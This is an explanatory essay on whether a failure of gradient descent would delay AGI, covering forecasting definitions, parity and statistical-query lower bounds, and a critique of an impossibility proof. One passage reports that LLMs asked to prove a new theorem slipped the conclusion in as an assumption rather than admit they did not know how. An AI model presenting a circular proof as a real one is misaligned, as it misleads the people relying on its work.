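# Would a failure of gradient descent delay AGI? Sufficiency, algorithmic limits and unseen barriers

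## What would it mean for gradient descent to fail?

Developers train nearly all leading AI systems with gradient descent. These systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine the output for each input. Training usually begins with parameters that give useless outputs. A formula measures how wrong the outputs are as a single number, the error, and gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling or the budget runs out.

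Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work skilled humans do, assume that training by gradient descent will get there with more computing power and modest changes. If that assumption is false, AGI may come later than forecast. But people use "gradient descent will fail" to describe several different events, some of which would not delay AGI.

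### One parameter, then billions

If a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)², the best value of w is 3. Gradient descent approaches that value using only the slope of the error at the current w, which is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the slope is −6, so raising w lowers the error. The update rule subtracts the slope times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes w to 1.08. These two steps reduce the error from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so w is about 2.97 after twenty steps.

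If the step size is 1.1 instead, the first step lands on 6.6, the next on −1.32, and w swings further from 3 each time. Training fails because the step size is too large, not because of a flaw in the idea of going downhill.

A real network has one slope per parameter, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. Developers estimate it from a small random batch of training examples, because using all the data for every step would take too much computation. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network would require about as many runs as there are parameters, which can number in the billions. Backpropagation instead computes all the slopes in one backward pass, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the error towards the input. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that training a network this way leads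 its inner units to represent useful features of the task, which earlier, simpler methods could not achieve.

For a function with many parameters, the backward method takes far less computation than the forward method. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, reports that the backward method computes the full gradient of a single error value with less than six times the work of running the function once, and typically two or three times. The forward method requires that much work for each parameter. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

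Backpropagation and gradient descent are separate, though people often conflate them. Backpropagation computes the slopes, and gradient descent is the rule that uses them to update the parameters. *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) makes the same distinction. A researcher could replace either one and keep the other.

Current training methods use the pair in several stages, which Abram Demski outlines in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. In pretraining, a large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, and the error is large when the model gave the actual next piece a low probability. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, itself trained on people's judgements, scores the outputs. Reinforcement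 learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, followed in 2024. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training strengthens the kind that led to correct results.

In reinforcement learning, a grader returns a score but no gradient. The standard way to get a gradient is to differentiate the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Training raises that probability for answers that scored well and lowers it for answers that scored badly. The target is therefore different from pretraining, but the kind of update is the same.

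### Faults that lie elsewhere

Demski gives a rough ceiling for each stage of training. Pretraining alone can at best reach whatever humans produce a lot of data for. Human feedback raises the ceiling to the human ability to tell better answers from worse ones, and checkable tasks raise it further. All three stages used gradient descent, yet the ceiling rose, so a limit that goes away when developers change the objective is not a limit of the learning algorithm.

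The same goes for the data, the architecture (how the network's parts connect) and the way a company deploys the finished system. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks AGI is probably further off, points out that LLMs have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. This could be a defect of gradient descent, but Demski replies with the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a human learns from. With some architectural changes and repeated passes over the same text, entrants reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They used gradient descent too, so architecture and training procedure explain at least part of the gap. The result doesn't establish more than that, because GPT-2 is a very low bar by now, and nobody can infer from it how much data a frontier system would need if its developers also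 tried to use less.

People sometimes agree that a model has failed but disagree about the cause. Demski found that when he asked the LLMs he used to prove a new theorem, they tended to slip the conclusion in as an assumption. He suspects the training objective is at fault, because it rewards models for satisfying a request, and admitting "I don't know how" does not satisfy it. Benson-Tilsen takes failures on novel problems as a sign that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas that nobody has had yet. A better objective would fix the problem within current methods if Demski is right, but not if Benson-Tilsen is. The observed mistake alone cannot settle which of them is right.

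A deployed model's failure to keep learning is the case most easily mistaken for a failure of gradient descent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 got 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 got 57, but both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Companies normally freeze a model's parameters when they release it. If a chatbot retains nothing from last week's conversation, that is little evidence about how well gradient descent learns from conversations, because no gradient descent took place. Running gradient descent after release might work, or it might overwrite older knowledge. The real problem of continual learning is how to learn lastingly from new experience after deployment without losing what was learned before.

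### Plateau, insufficiency and replacement

Suppose the fault does lie with the training method. There are still three things that could happen.

One kind of failure is a plateau, in which developers add computing power and the models stop improving. This would delay AGI if it came early enough and nothing restarted progress. A plateau may have little to do with the algorithm if, for example, it comes from a shortage of data. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND, cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. A plateau in one stage of training may also be short. Demski takes the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a sign that the leading companies will change their approach when an existing one stops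 producing gains.

Another possibility is insufficiency, meaning that current methods cannot, at any cost a developer could pay, teach a system some ability that AGI requires. Other abilities might keep improving as before. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written when GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 were new, predicts that pretraining will keep bringing progress but that no known avenue will be enough for AGI. So neither rising nor flat scores on existing tests would settle whether current methods are sufficient. The limit on cost matters because a training run that would need a trillion times the world's computing power to succeed is, for a forecaster, a failure. Such a failure would not necessarily be a fundamental limit, since a new architecture or procedure might remove it while keeping the same kind of learning algorithm.

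The most direct threat to a short timeline is that gradient descent turns out to be insufficient for AGI. This would cause a delay only if the method that replaces it arrives later than AGI would otherwise have come.

In the remaining case, gradient descent is replaced without having failed. Somebody finds a method that learns faster or more cheaply, and companies switch to it while gradient descent is still improving their models. In a history of the field, this would look like the end of gradient descent, but it would bring AGI forward or leave its date unchanged. A forecaster who treats replacement and insufficiency as one event ("I doubt we'll still be using gradient descent in 2040") and then lengthens their timeline to account for replacement has moved it in the wrong direction.

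### Sufficient for what, and in which sense?

Whether a method suffices for AGI depends on what AGI is, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that there is no agreement on this. Some commentators deny that AGI is possible, while others think a kind of it already exists. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use, ranging from doing most economically valuable work at human level to causing a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

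Some definitions of AGI settle the question without evidence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model Astra may have achieved AGI or made it imminent, and asks several researchers to define the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. By that definition, gradient descent has already produced AGI, so its failure could not cause a delay. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Because his standard includes how a system learns, an LLM could match skilled humans at every task and still not meet it. Defining AGI by the work a system can do leaves the question open to evidence, which is a good reason to use that definition here.

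An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. "My median is 2040" means half the probability lies before 2040 and half after, and two people with the same median can differ a great deal about the next five years. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed in a RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These sound like nearly the same event, but the medians are 69 years apart, so it is risky to compare forecasts without reading the question. (Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked it.) The review also separates the date when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from the dates when it comes into wide use and when it changes the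 economy. A failure of gradient descent could delay the first of these dates directly, and the later ones only by delaying the first.

The last term, "sufficient", has three senses. In the narrow sense, current training methods are sufficient if developers can reach AGI just by using more computing power, more data and bigger networks of the present kind. The middle sense also allows incremental changes, such as a new stage of reinforcement learning or a better memory component. The broad sense allows any system that gets its abilities through gradient-based training, however unfamiliar its design. The narrow claim implies the other two, so nobody should give it a higher probability than either of them. The meaning of "current methods" also depends on when a person made the claim. Someone who said in 2021 that current methods would not be enough was talking about pretraining. The companies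 have since added the two kinds of reinforcement learning, so the phrase now covers those as well.

Much of the public argument mixes these senses up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the standard example of an optimist about scaling. Sarma and colleagues cite his January 2026 prediction that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that LLMs of the current type cannot reach human-level intelligence at all. But his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, is also a deep network trained by gradient descent. It would learn abstract representations by observing the world, whereas an LLM learns by predicting text. Amodei is affirming sufficiency in the middle sense, which LeCun denies, but LeCun can consistently accept sufficiency in the broad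 sense. They disagree about language models, and LeCun is not arguing against gradient descent. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, comes closer to doing so. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

### The three quantities behind a delay

An older post, *Will scaling work*, predicts powerful AI by 2040 or sooner if scaling language models works, and a much longer wait if it does not. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* disputes the second prediction, because a new method might turn up soon even if LLMs can never be AGI. To conclude that AGI will be late because gradient descent is not enough, a forecaster needs to estimate the probability that current methods are insufficient, the cost of a replacement, and the time needed to find one.

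As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose current methods would produce AGI in 2032 if they are sufficient, but there is a 30% chance that they are not. In that case, researchers find a replacement in 2034 and need two more years to fund it and scale it up, so AGI arrives in 2036, four years late. The average delay is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 years, but the actual delay is either zero or four years. If researchers instead find the replacement in 2029, it is ready in 2031, and AGI is not delayed even though gradient descent was insufficient.

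Experts differ most visibly on the probability that gradient descent is insufficient, and anyone giving a probability has to say which sense of "insufficient" they mean. The middle sense is usually the relevant one for the date of AGI, since a radically new design takes time to discover even if gradient descent still trains it.

Cost covers the computing power for the new method and the work of rebuilding software and hardware around it. According to a comment under *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, the computation of a human lifetime is perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, or about $200,000 at the prices of the time. If a new method learned as efficiently as a brain, one training run could be cheap. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and the figure excludes the failed attempts before a successful run.

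If gradient descent is insufficient, the time needed to find its successor depends heavily on whether LLMs can help with the search. Demski thinks LLMs could keep some basic limitations and still become good enough at AI research to speed up the work of removing them. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that current systems lack the creativity to invent the architectures that would reach AGI, so people have to discover them at their own pace.

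## What counts as a fundamental limit of a learning algorithm?

A forecaster needs some idea of what could make a learning algorithm insufficient before estimating the probability that gradient descent is. The obvious place to look is learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from examples and how much data and computation they need. It includes impossibility theorems about gradient descent, but most concern artificial tasks and each holds only under particular conditions, so determining their relevance to AGI requires further analysis.

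### Four ways for learning to fail

Several kinds of limit could explain why a network never gets good at a task it is trained on. There may be no setting of the parameters that performs the task, which is a representation limit. A good setting may exist that training does not reach, which is an optimisation limit. The examples may be too few to separate the right rule from wrong rules that fit them equally well, which is a data limit. Or the examples may determine the rule, but every way of extracting it takes an infeasible amount of computation, which is a computational limit.

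*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats three problems as separate: what networks can represent, what they learn through training, and how well what they learn applies to new data. A proof about one usually implies nothing about the others.

A neural network can usually represent the function it needs to learn, but training it to do so is harder. Abbe and Sandon (2018) point out in *Provable limitations of deep learning* that a network of size about T² can express any yes-or-no function that a computer can work out in T steps. The number of examples required also grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. But finding the parameters with the lowest training error is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and few computer scientists expect one. Gradient descent often works anyway, but it has no general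 guarantee of success.

A learning problem can require little data but an enormous amount of computation. *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vempala and Wilmes, 2019) studies a family of degree-k polynomials in n variables for which the information-theoretic minimum is about k log n examples. But a broad class of algorithms that includes gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like n raised to some multiple of k. With n = 1,000 and k = 5, k log n is about 50, and n⁵ is 10¹⁵. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, even in the exponent, so these figures only roughly illustrate the gap.

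Some optimisation limits can easily be removed without replacing gradient descent. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) used gradient descent to train networks to recover the corners of a jagged line from its height at 100 points. With an ordinary fully connected layer, the number of training steps grows at least as fast as n^3.5, where n is the number of points. A convolutional layer, which applies one small filter everywhere, reduces this to about n^3. When they also rescaled the filter's inputs to remove the correlations between them, the number of steps no longer depended on n.

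### A test for fundamental limits

A limit is fundamental only if it applies at realistic sizes and no practical change to scale, data, architecture or procedure removes it while keeping the same kind of learning algorithm. For a forecast of AGI, it also has to concern an ability that AGI needs.

The coverage condition is hard to meet. A theorem about networks with one hidden layer does not cover deeper networks. Likewise, networks' tendency to overwrite old skills while learning new ones is a fundamental limit only if no gradient-based method can fix it.

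Size matters because many theorems hold "for all sufficiently large n", so a reader has to check whether that means 30 or 30,000. It is fair to count any workaround a developer would actually try, including buying extra labels, changing the architecture and letting the trained system run an ordinary computer program.

The condition about abilities needs two qualifications. AGI is measured against skilled human work, so if people cannot learn a task either, gradient descent's failure to learn it matters only if that work depends on the task. And if every possible algorithm fails at the task, a replacement for gradient descent would fail too. Cryptographers aim to choose ciphers that no algorithm can break, so a network's failure to break a good cipher is no evidence that some better learning method is missing.

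### Parity: a simple rule with almost no gradient

The best-studied candidate for a fundamental limit is learning parity. Somebody secretly picks a subset of the positions in an n-bit string. Each training example is a random n-bit string, labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. If n = 3 and the secret positions are the first and third, the string 101 is even and 110 is odd.

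Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct guess at the hidden subset predicts no better than chance. The subsets {1, 2} and {1, 3}, for example, give the same label when bits 2 and 3 are equal and different labels when they are not, so they agree on exactly half of all strings. The same holds for any two different subsets. A learner that has identified 24 of 25 hidden bits, and predicts with those 24, is therefore right only half the time.

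The gradient inherits this problem, and the proof is short. Write the label as h(x) = +1 for even and −1 for odd. Let p(x) be the network's output, and take the error to be ½(p(x) − h(x))², averaged over all strings x. For a single parameter, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes as that parameter changes. By the chain rule, the slope of the error is the average of (p(x) − h(x)) × g(x), which splits into two pieces:

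slope = average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

The first piece is the same for every hidden subset, so all the information about the subset is in the second piece, the correlation between g and the true parity function.

To see how large that correlation can be, treat each function as a vector with 2ⁿ entries, one per string. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets and therefore 2ⁿ parity functions. Since any two of them agree exactly half the time, their vectors are all at right angles to one another, and with suitable scaling each has length one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g's components along these directions add up to at most the squared length of g. That fixed total is spread over 2ⁿ directions. For a randomly chosen subset, the expected squared correlation is therefore at most the average of g(x)² divided by 2ⁿ. Adding up over all parameters gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz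 and colleagues:

variance of the gradient across hidden subsets ≤ G² / 2ⁿ

Here G² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the vector of all the rates g(x). The architecture affects the formula only through G, so a deeper or wider network still has 2ⁿ in the denominator.

In practice, a developer averages over a batch of m examples rather than all strings, and the sampling error in that average has a variance of roughly G²/m. This error hides the signal until m reaches about 2ⁿ. The table shows the calculation for three sizes.

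| | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hidden subsets | 1,024 | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Typical signal, as a fraction of G | 1/32 | 1/33,000 | 1/34 million |
| Examples before an averaged gradient shows the signal | about 1,000 | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Examples needed by Gaussian elimination | 10 and a few | 30 and a few | 50 and a few |

The signal is usable, though weak, at n = 10, but at n = 50 it is about as small as the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

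The last row of the table comes from school algebra. Let s₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the string 110 with the label "odd" gives s₁ + s₂ = 1. The string 100 with the label "odd" gives s₁ = 1, so s₂ = 0. The string 101 with the label "even" gives s₁ + s₃ = 0, so s₃ = 1, and the subset is {1, 3}. Gaussian elimination is the systematic version of this procedure. Abbe and Sandon note that slightly more than n random examples are enough for it, and at n = 50 it takes around a hundred thousand elementary operations.

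Experiments are consistent with the mathematics. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with 10n hidden units, more than enough to represent any parity on n bits. Its accuracy fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 it stayed at chance for as long as they trained it. Abbe and Sandon trained a network on pictures of a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed black squares, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network memorized its 1,000 training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. A linear equation solver would have needed fewer than 200 pictures to learn the rule.

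So parity is an almost pure optimisation limit, because the network can represent the answer, the data determine it, and a laptop can compute it instantly.

### Statistical queries

The parity argument extends to a large class of algorithms. In the statistical query model, introduced by the computer scientist Michael Kearns, a learner submits a function of an example and its label and gets back the average of that function over the data, correct to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because each slope is the average, over the examples, of a quantity the learner can specify in advance.

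Lower bounds in this model come from counting how many parities each query can rule out. When a learner queries a hidden parity, an answer that ignores the hidden subset is still accurate to within τ unless the query correlates with the true parity by more than τ. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem, at most 1/τ² parities correlate that strongly with any one query. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² subsets, so the learner needs about τ² × 2ⁿ queries.

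If τ = 0.001, the count for n = 100 is about 10²⁴ queries. One step of gradient descent makes one query per parameter, so a network with a trillion parameters would make 10¹⁸ queries in a million steps, a million times too few. For n = 50, the count is only about a billion, which a billion-parameter network makes in a single step. Counting queries therefore cannot by itself rule out an enormous network whose parameters each test a different batch of subsets. Ordinary networks are not built like that, but the example shows that an exponential formula does not prove the task infeasible at every size.

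Like parity, modular multiplication is hard for gradient descent to learn. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) studied multiplication by a secret number a, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. They proved that the variance of the gradient across different values of a shrinks roughly like 1/√p. With a small prime such as 97, networks can learn the rule after a long period without visible progress, but with larger primes they never learn it. Someone who knows modular arithmetic needs only one example to find a, because dividing the output by the input (modulo p) gives a.

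Some small neural networks are also hard for gradient descent to learn. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) considers targets computed by a network with one hidden layer of m units, on n-dimensional inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Gradient descent on the squared error needs a number of queries that grows like n to a power proportional to log m, which is faster than any fixed power of n once m grows with n. The proof uses a specially constructed family of networks that are orthogonal to one another, as the parities are, so it does not show that a typical small network is hard to learn.

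### The conditions on real training

To apply these theorems to an actual training run, one has to check how they treat noise, averaging, initialisation and symmetry.

The theorems require some noise in the gradient, since an infinitely precise gradient would still contain the tiny signal. The noise can be exponentially small, so at large n the rounding error on a real computer is enough. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the same amount of noise in the labels, rather than in the gradient, would not harm Gaussian elimination. Their theorem for parity states that gradient descent fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, with noise of variance at least 2^(−n/10) and similar limits on the step size and the range of the gradients. At n = 400, that covers runs of up to about a trillion steps. At n = 50, it covers only runs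 of fewer than 32 steps, which is of no practical use, so the case against gradient descent rests on the variance bound and on experiments.

Averaging is the more delicate condition. Full gradient descent averages over all the data, whereas stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters after a single random example or a small batch. Abbe and Sandon prove a bound that includes the batch size m:

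accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^¼

In this formula, σ is the size of the noise, and J measures how far training would move the parameters if the labels were random. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen target functions, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parity. With m = 1, the right-hand side can exceed 1, in which case the bound rules nothing out. Even if J/σ is only 100, m must exceed 1.6 billion before the formula guarantees any errors. The bound is therefore informative only when gradients are averaged over far more examples than an ordinary training batch contains.

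The difference arises because a single example gives an exact equation about the hidden subset, while averaging over many examples loses most of the information in each equation. SGD is therefore not a statistical query algorithm. As Goel and colleagues explain, an unconditional lower bound for SGD would prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science, so nobody should expect one soon. In 2026, Zhao still treats noisy gradient descent as a kind of statistical query algorithm and lower bounds for SGD as a separate, subtler problem.

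Initialisation matters because a developer who knew the hidden subset could set the initial parameters to compute its parity. The theorems therefore concern either an unknown target or a network that starts from random parameters.

*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) analyses a separate weakness that comes from random starting parameters. A fully connected network with random starting parameters treats all its inputs alike, so shuffling the input bits doesn't affect how well it learns. If it can learn one function, it can therefore learn every shuffled version of that function. When the shuffled versions are very diverse, no single direction of parameter change improves performance on many of them, and noisy gradient descent fails. On strings of bits, such a network, however deep, can do better than guessing only if the target correlates noticeably with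 the parity of a few bits, or of all but a few.

They also have a result for SGD with single examples. The task is to add up n numbers, each +1 or −1, and give the remainder after division by 8, learning from examples with some noise in the answers. This is easy to compute, but a fully connected network with random starting parameters cannot learn it efficiently if, as is standard in cryptography, we assume that recovering a hidden parity from partly wrong labels is hard. The argument again uses symmetry. Flipping the signs of some inputs doesn't change how well such a network learns, so if it could learn this task, it could also learn the version with an unknown pattern of flips, which would solve the cryptographic problem.

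The theorems apply less directly to language models. A language model's architecture is less symmetrical than a fully connected network because it takes account of each word's position. More importantly, the theorems describe learning that starts from random parameters, and a pretrained model learning something new doesn't start there. Developers mostly train from random parameters only once per model, on text full of patterns that do give partial credit.

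### Writing out the steps

The easiest way to make parity learnable is to supply more than the final answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with tuples of small images, each containing one line that slopes up or down. The label for the whole tuple was the parity of the slopes. A network trained only on that label succeeded with one or two images and failed completely with three. When they also labelled the slope in each image, training succeeded quickly with larger tuples too, even though they gave that version 2,500 training steps and the failing version 20,000.

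The same idea works on hidden subsets of bits. Suppose 25 of 50 bits are hidden, and every training example includes a running total: the parity of the first hidden bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each entry after the first is the parity of two earlier items, the previous total and one new bit. At the last step there are 74 earlier items, which form about 2,700 possible pairs, compared with 10¹⁵ possible subsets in the original problem. Gradient descent learns parities of a few bits well. Wies and others proved in 2022 that supervised intermediate steps make parity learnable, and Kim and Suzuki proved this in 2024 for transformers (the architecture of current language models) that write out a chain of thought.

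However, somebody has to provide the intermediate steps. In this example, the running totals make an impossible optimisation problem easy because they almost reveal the hidden subset, but only someone who already knows that subset could produce them. For much of human knowledge, the steps are easy to obtain because textbooks, proofs and code already contain them.

Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't supply the correct intermediate steps. Suppose a model writes out a chain of running totals for a guessed subset. If the subset is wrong at all, the final answer is right half the time, so a near miss gets the same average reward as a wild guess. Only the exact subset gets more, and the model would have to find it by luck. A chain of thought helps with parity when training starts from good example chains, or when the model already knows a general method it can apply.

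### A network that can imitate any learner

A much stronger result appears to favour gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that SGD is universal. If some algorithm can learn a task, such as parity, from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then SGD can train some network of polynomial size, with suitable starting parameters, to nearly the same accuracy, using one example at a time. The starting parameters do not depend on which function the network will have to learn, and the result still holds with a small amount of noise.

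The construction turns the network into a computer, with some of the network's parameters serving as memory. The designer arranges the rest so that each gradient step stores information from the latest example in chosen memory cells and leaves the computing parts intact. These fixed circuits carry out whatever algorithm the designer has built in, such as Gaussian elimination. A correct prediction produces no error and hence no update, so the memory would fill up with a biased selection of examples. Abbe and Sandon correct for this by feeding in random bits.

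This is useless as a recipe for building AI, because the designer must already have the learning algorithm or else build in a general procedure that covers every algorithm within fixed limits on time and examples. Gradient descent only provides a roundabout way of writing to memory. Abbe and Boix-Adserà stress that the carefully assigned starting parameters are far from any architecture that has succeeded in practice. Abbe and Sandon themselves see no obvious practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with an SGD imitation of it.

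If another efficient algorithm can learn a task from examples, the theorem still prevents critics from proving that no network trained by SGD can learn it. Sufficiency in the broad sense, where any gradient-trained system counts, is therefore almost impossible to refute with this kind of mathematics. But it is also almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive, because a system whose starting parameters encode a still-unknown algorithm would count as gradient-trained, and finding that algorithm could take decades.

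### Does parity pass the test?

Parity binds at realistic sizes. Thirty bits defeated a modest network, and real inputs are far larger than that.

The known limits do not cover gradient descent in general. The strongest theorems apply to noisy gradients averaged over very many examples. The results for ordinary SGD assume random, symmetrical starting parameters and an unproved conjecture from cryptography, and the universality theorem rules out extending them to all networks.

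It also fails the test of having no workarounds. Intermediate labels remove the difficulty, and a language model can avoid it by recognising the problem and writing a short program for Gaussian elimination. In the second case, gradient descent never learns the hidden subset, but it has trained a system that can solve the problem by other means, much as a mathematician would.

It is unclear whether AGI needs to learn anything like parity. Abbe and Sandon doubted in 2018 that ordinary tasks with images and sounds resemble it. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A random network can easily happen to compute a function that correlates with that pixel, and gradient descent can then improve on it. This is an empirical claim, not a theorem, but two decades of progress on images, speech and text support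 it. Vempala and Wilmes offer a partial explanation. They proved that, for one simple type of network, gradient descent learns the smooth, low-degree part of a function faster than the jagged part. Gradient descent is well suited to tasks where learning the coarse structure already reduces the error.

Parity is thus a real limit on plain gradient training from final answers, but it is not a fundamental limit, and it is weak evidence for a delay to AGI. A similar limit on scientific discovery would be more worrying. Some scientific ideas may be useless until every piece is in place, so that no measure of error improves along the way and nobody can write down the steps in advance. Gradient descent on results alone would have trouble finding such ideas. But people do not find them by blind search either, and a gradient-trained system might also learn whatever people do instead, perhaps drawing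 analogies or borrowing methods from other fields. To use the parity theorems against current methods, a critic would have to name a skill that people do acquire and show that a system could not learn it from either human writing or partial success.

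## Has anyone proved that machine learning cannot reach AGI?

Nobody has. In the best-known attempt, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that learning human-like behaviour as a whole from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could carry it out. Their theorem covers every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, so if it applied to AGI, a successor to gradient descent would fail as well.

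### Human behaviour as a learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants to build human-level AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. The engineer can use any learning method and can draw error-free examples from a distribution, D. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour that a person might show in it. Both are written as strings of bits, and the situation has at most n bits. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a fixed size K, that picks human behaviours more often than chance.

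This is a very low bar. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours in some situation, a random choice is right 25% of the time, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin. The margin can shrink as n grows, as long as it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. The learning method is allowed to fail most of the time. The engineer can also assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. The theorem holds even if that program runs quickly, because all the difficulty lies in finding it.

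The proof is a reduction, the standard way of showing that one problem is at least as hard as another. The other problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is intractable.

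Now suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Anyone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the program it produces on new examples. If the program gets 60% of 10,000 new labels right, some short program beats chance, so the first case must hold. In the second case no such program exists, so the score stays near 50%. A single run might miss a program that does exist, but repeated runs make this unlikely. Even if the method succeeds in only one run out of 100, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000. A fast method for learning human behaviour would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

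Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast solution would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Calling it intractable assumes that this is impossible, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Questioning that assumption is a weak objection to the argument, since modern cryptography depends on assumptions at least as strong.

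Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys" whose resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing. They say building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. In the Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, van Rooij called AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". The paper also contains a more modest claim, that nobody can call AGI inevitable without having a tractable way to build it. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 isn't calling it inevitable.

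### The gap in the proof

The most direct reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which later appeared in the same journal as the original paper. Guerzhoy first shows that the original proof must contain a mistake, then looks for it.

The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps work if "picture" replaces "situation" and "label" replaces "behaviour". They would then show that nobody can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, but a neural network learned to do that in 2012. Guerzhoy adds a trivial task because a defender might dismiss ImageNet as one lucky success at one size. The proof would also rule out learning to decide whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy for pictures of any size.

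The mistake is that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program can generate samples from. The reduction depends on the second meaning, because it runs the learning method on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might do badly on those data, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

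The appendix to the original paper does require the method to work whatever the distribution. With that requirement the proof works, but "learning human behaviour" then means learning any function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is too much to ask of any learner. The theorem is also not the lower bound on real difficulty that van Rooij and colleagues say it is. They made the engineer's job easier by supplying perfect data but harder by demanding success on every distribution, and they did not show that the first change outweighs the second.

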